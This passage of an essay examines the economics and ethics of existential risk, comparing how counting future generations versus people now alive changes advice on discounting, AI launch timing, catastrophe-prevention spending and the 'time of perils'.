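Economists sometimes add an allowance for extinction to *δ*, although its justification is different. A benefit promised for 3026 is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Under the steady 0.1% hazard in the earlier example, the benefit should count for 37% of its value. If one dangerous decade is followed by safety, it should count for about 89%. The allowance is a forecast of extinction risk, so people can reduce it by making the world safer.

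### The Paradox of Doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) concluded that taking extinction seriously would make people less patient, so they would not plan further ahead. In their model, everyone has the same yearly risk of dying, *m*, at every age, and humanity has a yearly extinction risk, *M*. These two risks are people's only reasons to prefer the present.

A purely selfish person has a probability of (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) of being alive next year, so they give next year's consumption that fraction of the weight they give this year's. They don't care whether only they die or everyone does.

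Someone who cares about a whole line of descendants calculates differently. If the birth rate is *b*, the family changes in size by a factor of (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*) each year while humanity survives, and next year's weight is

(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*)

When births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors multiply to 1, leaving only 1 − *M*. Individual deaths no longer make this person impatient, because descendants will enjoy whatever the dead leave behind. Nothing replaces humanity after extinction, so extinction risk keeps its full effect. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare arrives at the same weight in the long run. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's point of view, from which reproduction makes up for only part of the risk of death because a child carries only half of a parent's genes.

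Suppose *m* is 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years, and people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 2.6% to 3.5%, and the family-minded person's rises from 0.1% to 1%. For the family-minded person, a benefit a century away drops from 90% of its full value to 37%. For the selfish person, it drops from 7% to 3%. A higher estimate of extinction risk therefore matters most to the people who were willing to invest in the long term.

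Growiec and Prettner infer that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it, since prevention is a long-term investment too. They make an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

That exception is broad. In the family version of the model, with constant welfare, the future is worth 1/*M* years, or 100 years at a risk of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. A measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% would be worth 900 years of welfare, and news of the danger would be a strong reason to fund it. If nobody can reduce the 1% risk, however, averting some other threat only preserves a future worth 100 years. A warning about extinction should therefore strengthen the case for prevention when it comes with a credible remedy, and weaken it otherwise. Growiec and Prettner derived their result from assumptions about rational planners and did not test whether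 people who hear such warnings become less patient.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Very large futures can dominate the calculation even if they are very unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of humanity filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number of future people, far more than any smaller future adds. Even their "low" estimate of 10^18 corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. For a reader who thinks such odds are too small to guide a decision, only the last column of the table applies, and most of the advantage over mosquito nets disappears there.

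A troubling example is the choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people on average, but if you take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always recommends such gambles when the prize is big enough.

Avoiding fanaticism is difficult without accepting something equally strange. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which someone with a guaranteed good outcome is offered a swap for a 99.9% chance of an outcome a thousand times better. The swap looks good, and so does each further swap on similar terms, but after enough of them the person has almost no chance of success. To stop the sequence, they must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of success,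 no matter how much better the outcome would be.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities are not so tiny when a whole society makes the decision. They estimate that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000. People wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. A single donor who gives $10,000 would reduce the risk from AI by only 1 in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about that case. They count fanaticism among the weakest points in their argument.

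### How much the living should give up

Holt worries that counting the deep future would make slaves of the living. Toby Ord put existential risk this century at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries. Halving the risk would raise that to 12 centuries, and removing every human-made danger would raise it to 10,000, because only Ord's small natural risk would remain. Each further cut in risk is worth more than the last, so Holt sees no point "short of bankruptcy" at which sacrifice should stop.

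His figures hold only if people living today can lower the risk for every later century as well. If they halve it for this century only, the expected future grows from 6 centuries to 6.5. That benefit is still large, but it could not justify unlimited sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a moral limit on how much people can be asked to sacrifice, rich societies are nowhere near it.

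Karri Heikkinen raises a different worry, arguing that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit how far many small claims can combine to outweigh one large claim. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 25 billion, which barely benefits any particular future person. The same money spent on mosquito nets would save somebody's life. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton who fought in the Second World War also made almost no difference to any other individual, yet we still think some Britons had a duty to fight. But they acknowledge that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

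### Present harms and accountability

The philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known political case against longtermism in two essays in 2021. Torres argued that longtermists treat survivable disasters, including climate change, as relatively minor, and that someone could use their reasoning to excuse serious harm. Defenders complained that Torres quoted longtermists selectively. For example, when Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", he was describing what standard utilitarians should conclude, and he is not a utilitarian.

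Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar criticism of the debate about superintelligence in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people. They argue that once somebody multiplies even a 1% risk by countless future generations, no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh it. In their view, this calculation looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it favours whatever is easiest to count. It also suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding safety research while avoiding questions about discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI, or the effects of data centres on their neighbours.

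Loi and colleagues also point to political influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the same movement as longtermism, paid for a fellow to work with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that such ideas could reach the Senate, but not that they displaced any particular measure against present harms.

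Longtermists usually reply that the world spends so little on preventing extinction that a large increase would barely affect other spending. Holt, following Ord, reports that the world spends more than a hundred times as much on ice cream as on protecting itself from its own technology. Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim to present levels of spending, and are unsure whether it would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the far future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard arguments do not show that the far future should determine nearly every choice.

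This answers the complaint about money better than the complaint about attention. Legislators have limited time, and a hearing about extinction may replace one about discrimination. Even so, the two causes overlap more than Loi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and complain that longtermists neglect this risk. But Greaves and MacAskill worry about a related risk, that a dictator could use an AI police force to stay in power indefinitely. Courts and regulators that can hold the users of AI to account today would help guard against that.

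The criticism that longtermism suits business has also become harder to defend. Some of the people most worried about extinction, such as Soares, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which would cost those companies a great deal.

Greaves and MacAskill say that concern for the future does not justify atrocities. They regard the most serious moral prohibitions as absolute or nearly so, and think there is almost always another way to do about as much good. For example, they write that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. They make this point in a footnote, and that placement may not reassure readers who fear that large numbers of future people will be used to override rights.

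## Where the two time scales give different advice

Counting future people can change the best date for launching superintelligence by decades. It makes much less difference to whether governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes, because protecting people alive today already justifies spending more than governments do.

### A rule for when to launch

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence whenever they liked, and a launch today would end in catastrophe with probability *P*. Safety research removes a share *k* of that risk each year. But waiting also carries an annual hazard *d* that something else destroys the chance of benefiting before the launch.

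One more year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by *k* · *P*. The same year carries a probability *d* of losing whatever the launch could have brought, which was a 1 − *P* chance of success. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*k* · *P* > *d* · (1 − *P*)

The best moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal, which happens at

*P* = *d* / (*k* + *d*)

This is the rule in Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment, which was mainly about the survival of humanity as a whole. Bostrom later applied a similar rule to people now alive. The choice of time scale affects the rule through *d*. For a person with 40 years left, *d* is about 2.5%. For humanity, it is the yearly chance of extinction from dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented. Binder's example value of 0.1% is assumed rather than estimated.

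Suppose research removes risk at a rate of 10% a year and launching today would carry a 50% risk. With the personal hazard of 2.5%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20%, after about 9 years. With the civilisational hazard of 0.1%, it is when the risk has fallen to about 1%, after about 39 years. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival should therefore want to launch about 30 years later than the average living person should.

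The two standards conflict only when the risk is between 1% and 20%. Both favour waiting above that range and launching below it. Most warnings in autumn 2026 put the danger at 10% or more, so the two sides could agree now even if they would disagree later.

Faster safety research brings the two dates closer together. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger systems and making them safer. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year. Nobody has measured that rate. Gan derived it from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe and that strict regulation could cut this to about 40%. The last column of the table applies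 the same rate to the launch risk in Binder's rule.

| Hazard while waiting | Best risk at launch if research removes 10% a year | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait if research removes 64% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person with 40 years left) | 20% | 9 years | 3 years |
| 0.75% (the world's present death rate) | 7% | 20 years | 4 years |
| 0.1% (humanity, Binder's example) | 1% | 39 years | 6 years |
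| 0.01% (humanity, if other dangers are small) | 0.1% | 62 years | 8 years |

Competition may make even these differences irrelevant. In Gan's scenario, a rival would catch up about a year after the leading developer stopped, so a pause can last only a year. Someone who wants to wait three years and someone who wants to wait six should both pause for the full year. Gan calculates that a year spent entirely on safety research could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, if development then resumed at its original pace and all the spare computing power still went to safety. That holds even if research is about 30% less productive than the forecasters' judgements imply. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

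### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the hazard and the pace of research are constant, that a successful launch ends the danger for good, that all successes are equally valuable, and that any failure is total. It also gives no value to the years before the launch, which is reasonable only if life afterwards is very long or very good. Bostrom's model includes those years and a small risk of death after the launch, and gives 9.4 years for the first example.

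The rule also assumes that only superintelligence can bring the benefits, so it may overstate the losses from waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added other sources of growth to Jones's earlier model of AI and economic growth, and found that this weakened the case for accepting high levels of risk.

Concern for the deep future can also favour a risky launch. If research stopped making a launch safer, *k* would be zero and the highest acceptable risk would rise to 100%. A permanent hazard of 0.1% a year would eventually end humanity anyway, so even a launch with a 90% risk would improve humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely. This argument fails if people can remove the hazard in other ways, such as better defences against pandemics and fewer nuclear weapons.

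The case for a long wait also depends on what would follow a failed launch. Someone who counts every good life, human or not, might think that AIs that replaced humanity could have good lives too. If a future run by such AIs kept half the value of a human one, the level of risk at which it would be best for humanity to launch would double, from 1% to 2%. Someone judging by the deep future would accept the 20% risk that suits the average living person only if the AI future kept about 95% of the value. If the AIs were not conscious, that future could have no value at all.

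Binder also concluded that publishing a new safety technique might increase the danger, because private and common interests differ. A government that put its own chance of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year would launch AI at a risk of about 9%, well above the level that is best for humanity. If a new technique cut the risk of a launch from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait.

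But without the technique, the same government would have waited less than three years and then launched at 9%, which is a worse gamble. Publication does harm only if other people would have used those years to stop the launch or to make it much safer.

### What a year of delay costs

A simpler comparison of the standards looks at what humanity loses if superintelligence arrives a year later. At the present death rate, about 0.75% of the world's population would die in that year and lose their chance to benefit. If only living people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of a fatal launch by more than about 0.75 percentage points, or somewhat less if the launch would probably fail anyway.

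In the earlier example of astronomical waste, starting a year late loses only one part in a billion of the whole future, and an equally small reduction in risk would make up for it. To make up for the year's delay to people alive today, the reduction would have to be 7.5 million times as large.

That ratio greatly exaggerates the practical difference, because a late start is not humanity's main loss from delay either. Another catastrophe might happen during the extra year, and if the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected loss is a million times greater than the loss of a year's use of the galaxies. To be worthwhile for humanity, a year's delay then has to lower the launch risk by about 0.1 percentage points. The threshold for living people is only about 7.5 times as high.

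McAleese guesses that risk would fall by one percentage point a year from a starting level of 50%. That is ten times the improvement needed to justify delay for humanity, but close to the borderline for living people. At the actual death rate of 0.75% a year, they gain from each further year of waiting until the research is finished, half a century from now. At a death rate of 2.5%, waiting a year at a 50% risk loses 1.25 points and gains only one, so they should launch today. Neither rate is right for the whole period, since today's population would die faster as it aged. When safety improves this slowly, the advice from the lifetime standard changes with the death rate used.

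### Spending that both standards support

Spending money to prevent a catastrophe doesn't take a cure away from anyone, so people who disagree about delay may agree about spending. Shulman and Thornley test this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people.

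The calculation starts with Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these happening is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

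Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. It also includes steps to prevent nuclear war and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

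A catastrophe that kills five billion out of nine billion people would kill five ninths of Americans, if everyone's risk is equal. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. American agencies put a dollar value on saving a life by looking at how much people pay for safer products, or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, which is still more than the package costs.

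They chose cautious values for almost everything except the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans cover the cost only if the package reduces the risk by at least about 0.08 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

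The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States a total of $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

### How much to spend on AI safety

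Where Shulman and Thornley assess a single package, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a country should spend before more safety stops being worth the money. Jones also uses Covid-19 as a comparison. In 2020, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income, mainly by restricting their own activity, to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

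In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, at the end of which a single extinction risk either strikes or passes. Future generations count for nothing. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* · *δ* · *V*

Here *δ* is the extinction risk and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If a life is valued at $10 million, *V* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share is also about 1.8%.

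The full model replaces that fixed *η* with a curve. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of its income every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In ten million runs with randomly chosen assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of the runs. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%. The published version keeps the more modest conclusion that spending at least 1% of income a year makes sense in most of the cases Jones considers.

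The large percentages are hard to reconcile with the assumptions. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's income. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's income and remove only two thirds of that risk. The calculation seems to treat a sum worth paying once as worth paying every year. If costs and benefits are both measured in years of income, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

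Whether any spending is worthwhile can then depend on whose lives count. Counting one future generation triples the value of survival in the model, so the first dollar would return about $1.25, enough to justify some spending. Raising the estimated risk without any spending from 1% to 10% has a stronger effect. The first dollar would then return about $4, even if only people now alive count.

How much the money reduces risk matters just as much. On the baseline assumptions, the first $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.01 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce risk by at least ten times as much, although they spread it over three kinds of danger and begin with the cheapest measures. Evidence about what safety research achieves would do more to settle this difference than an argument about future generations.

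### Where agreement ends

Once governments have paid for everything that living people would find worth the money, someone who counts the deep future will still want them to spend more. In Shulman and Thornley's examples, governments could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. They could also build underground colonies whose residents stay permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. To afford all this quickly, they would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

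Shulman and Thornley think this extra spending would reduce existential risk by comparatively little, partly because the best measures would already be in place and partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly they set in.

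The two standards differ more sharply on refuges. A shelter that let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and start again would hardly change the life expectancy of anyone now alive, but it might save all of humanity's future.

The lifetime standard can justify spending more to prevent nuclear war than the deep-future standard does. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that one would permanently destroy humanity's potential at 0.1%. Preventing such a war would save billions of living people, while someone trying to protect the distant future with the same budget might move money to AI and pandemics. The actual contrast is less stark, since a war that humanity survived could leave it more exposed to other dangers.

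The advice differs most for dangers that will arrive after everyone now alive has died. Suppose a measure taken today would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in 150 years by 0.1 percentage points. It has no value to present people unless they care about what happens after their deaths. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts future citizens but discounts them heavily. The $1.27 trillion benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation shrinks to about $15 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year, and to about $50 million at 7%. Someone who counts future lives equally would not apply this discount.

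Even then, it may be sensible to leave a distant danger to later generations, who will know more about it and probably have better technology. The two standards give different advice mainly when people must act early, for example to prevent a regime that nobody could later remove.

### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds to governments using the deep-future standard. If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, almost any sacrifice by the living is worth a slightly lower risk of extinction. Most citizens don't care that much about people who may never exist. They would vote out a government that acted on this view, and Shulman and Thornley think imposing the policy despite their opposition would be wrong. Bostrom told critics of his paper on timing that an impersonal view is even further from how governments make decisions than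 the person-affecting one.

Even if a moral view is true, its unpopularity limits what an elected government can do, so Shulman and Thornley start from what citizens themselves want. People already pay for things that bring them no personal benefit, such as protecting wilderness they will never visit. Cost-benefit analysis can include such payments. The US Justice Department, for example, has counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but they would commit to not pressing for spending beyond what citizens support.

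Some evidence suggests that people are open to persuasion. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But the participants were making moral judgements and did not have to pay anything, so the $5 remains a guess.

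A lack of altruism also can't explain why governments neglect measures that would benefit their own voters. Shulman and Thornley blame a collective action problem. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but a person who campaigns for it bears much of the burden and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Growiec and Prettner blame impatience more, and want binding treaties on weapons and international coordination on AI to make up for it. Present governments would still have to support such treaties, but the treaties could make it harder for later governments to break those commitments.

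Shulman and Thornley's compromise works less well for delaying superintelligence. If a successful launch would cure ageing and disease, waiting 39 years instead of 9 is a far larger sacrifice than paying five dollars a year. At the present death rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in the extra 30 years. Voters who care somewhat about posterity might accept part of that delay, but a survey about whether extinction is uniquely bad cannot show how much.

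## Whether the present is unusually dangerous

Waiting 39 years instead of 9 for a safer launch is worthwhile only if humanity then survives for a very long time. Under Binder's rule it does, because a successful launch is assumed to end the danger for good. If every later century were as dangerous as this one, the extra caution would achieve much less. The deep-future standard therefore can't guide present decisions without a forecast of how risk will change.

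### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad begins with a simple model from Toby Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century's value counts only if humanity survives that century.

Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − *r*. It then has that century's value and faces the same future all over again. If *W* is the expected value of the whole future, then

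*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*)

which gives

*W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v*, the equivalent of four safe centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* · *r*, and surviving it is worth *v* + *W*, or *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives a gain of *f* · *v*, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, a gain of 0.5*v*. Halving a 2% risk also gains 0.5*v*, because it improves the chance of survival by one percentage point instead of ten but protects a future worth ten times as much.

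In this model, a given reduction in extinction risk is worth less when the risk is high, although people who warn of a high risk usually take it as a reason to think prevention overwhelmingly important. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5*v* if it starts at 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* if it starts at 20%.

Half a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, but it is no longer far larger than the benefit from every other cause. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20%, $100 spent on AI safety saves an average of 0.05 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, twice as many as the same amount spent on mosquito nets. Under their most cautious estimate of the future, that $100 would save an average of 100 lives.

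Longer-lasting measures help less than one might expect. Halving the risk in every future century would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*. Cutting the risk by 90% in every century would raise the value to 49*v*, but Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could still reduce risk that much millions of years from now.

The result is weaker if later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, halving a 20% risk gains 2.5*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 22.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, about 300*v*. Value might grow with the cube if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad thinks such a determined expansion is unlikely, and a late start would shrink the gain because humanity would probably die out first. But his conclusion that prevention has only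 modest value depends on growth being slow or late.

### If the danger passes

The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many worlds acquire the power to destroy themselves and only some learn to control it in time. The idea is familiar inside the AI industry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens one question, it would be how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

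Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value, *v*, and a later future worth 999*v*, for a total of 1,000*v*. The chance of survival is 80%, so the expected value is 800*v*. Halving this century's risk raises the chance to 90% and the expected value to 900*v*. That gain of 100*v* is 200 times what the same halving would add if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century. If the risk does fall to 0.1%, $100 spent on AI safety would save about ten lives on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

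The case for prevention is weaker if risk stays high forever, because whatever we save will probably be lost soon afterwards. It is stronger if the dangerous period is short, since one success then protects everything that follows. In that case, as people expect, halving this century's risk gains more when the risk is higher. If the risk were 2% instead of 20%, halving it would gain only 10*v*.

The value of prevention depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far it falls afterwards. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how many centuries of human life are gained by halving this century's risk, if each dangerous century carries a 20% risk.

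| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 centuries | 8.1 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 centuries | 4.4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 centuries | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 centuries | 0.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Thorstad's text values a 10% cut at 160 centuries when the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. His formula and his own table give 16.)

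If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the safe future after it adds little expected value, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of reaching it. Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

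Risk need not drop suddenly, however. If the 20% risk shrank by a third every century, humanity would have a slightly better than even chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The total risk still to come is what matters, and a steady decline can keep it small even if the danger lasts for many generations.

Reducing the present risk can be very valuable even if the danger probably won't pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the time of perils lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.1%, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% permanently. They should value halving the present risk at about 10*v*, nearly all of which comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls.

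### Space and wiser institutions

Thorstad argues that anyone who expects the danger to pass must explain why, because if new technology has made the present dangerous, better technology might make the future more dangerous still. This is fair, but people who expect the risk to stay high must also explain why. The fossil record rules out a natural extinction risk anywhere near 20% a century, so they already believe the risk rose suddenly. Whether it then stays high or falls depends on the technologies that caused the rise.

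Settling space is the oldest proposal for ending the period of danger. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do it, and Derek Parfit thought the present would become less critical once people had spread to other planets. Settlement would help protect humanity against asteroids, because two planets are very unlikely to be struck in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from all natural dangers this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six, so removing them would barely change the total. Thorstad also doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against a hostile superintelligence.

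Distance would protect people better if they lived around many stars, since a warning might arrive years before the danger did. Spreading that far will take millennia, which puts it towards the bottom of the table. Some writers also think settling space would increase the risk by causing wars.

Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. On unity, for example, he argues that a world government would answer to 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and to fewer than seven times as many as China or India. It would therefore have at most 20 times as much reason as any of these countries to prevent extinction, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold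 reduction.

The comparison is too simple, because risk need not fall in proportion to a government's concern. Two rival states may each find it rational to build a dangerous weapon that a single government covering both would have no reason to build. The effects of several improvements can also multiply. If unity cut the risk by a factor of 20 and better monitoring cut the remaining risk by a factor of ten, the result would be the 200-fold reduction.

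Thorstad is more persuasive about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and such reforms have increased attention to climate change. But voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are, for the reason Shulman and Thornley gave when discussing spending.

### AI as the way out

Many people worried about AI expect a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent other catastrophes, as McAleese suggested. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission because he aims his argument at people who are pessimistic about the present, many of them mainly because of AI.

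Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, breaks this version of the time of perils into 18 premises. Six concern the present danger, such as whether somebody will deploy AI that seeks power. Five concern the escape from it:

- Well-behaved AI can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop badly behaved AI.
- It stays well behaved indefinitely.
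- No malicious person or group ever controls it.
- No danger that nobody has thought of turns up.

The other seven concern the value of a long future, including the lives of animals and digital minds, and the moral theory needed to add up that value.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole story would have a 0.00038% chance of being true. That chance would be 0.56% at 75% each, and 15% at 90% each. Bernard thinks a low probability is reasonable, and warns that anyone who relies on this story alone may be basing their actions on a chance below 1%.

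These figures probably make the story look less likely than it is. Bernard acknowledges that the premises are linked and that some may be unnecessary. For example, an AI that can prevent pandemics is more likely to be able to stop other AIs too. Only the five premises about escape determine whether AI can end the danger. If each had a 75% chance of being true, there would be a 24% chance that all five hold, even if they were independent. Bernard does not calculate how the value of prevention changes with the length of the dangerous period. A companion study, Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, extends Ord's model to allow such comparisons.

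The belief that AI is dangerous tends to go with the belief that it could protect us. If AI could soon be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity, there is some reason to think that a friendly AI could be powerful enough to protect it. Someone who doubts that AI will be so powerful should expect less danger and less protection from it. The hardest position to defend is that AI could easily destroy us but could do little to prevent other disasters.

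Power alone would not be enough, though. A system might have to watch every laboratory in the world to prevent engineered pandemics, and people might refuse to give up so much freedom. AI could also speed up arms races or make dangerous technology easier to invent. And the protection would have to last, because the gain of 100*v* comes almost entirely from centuries in the distant future.

### Growth that pays for safety

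Economists have a more general reason to expect risk to fall. As people become richer, an extra holiday or a larger house matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show how this could make existential risk rise at first and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar theory about pollution.

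In their model, the annual hazard *h* is

*h* = *c* · *A*^*α* · *x*^*β*

where *c* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as the cost of bans. In their main example, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard, while giving up half of consumption cuts it to a quarter. After technology doubles, society could therefore keep its old standard of living, spend the whole increase on safety and end up with half the hazard it started with.

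How much a society spends on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the Ramsey formula calls *η*. If *η* is above 1, extra consumption can improve life only up to a limit. A rich society near that limit keeps spending more on safety, and the hazard falls fast enough to give it a chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe. If *η* is 1 or less, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with common estimates.

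In their simulation, a planner does nothing about existential risk for the first century after 1949. The hazard is about 0.1% a year now, peaks around 2049 and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. They chose some of the settings to make the graph clear, so 2049 is not a forecast. In the long run the hazard falls by only about 0.4% a year, and by their formulas it takes more than 1,000 years to reach 0.1% a century. This time of perils is much longer than the one that gives the gain of 100*v*.

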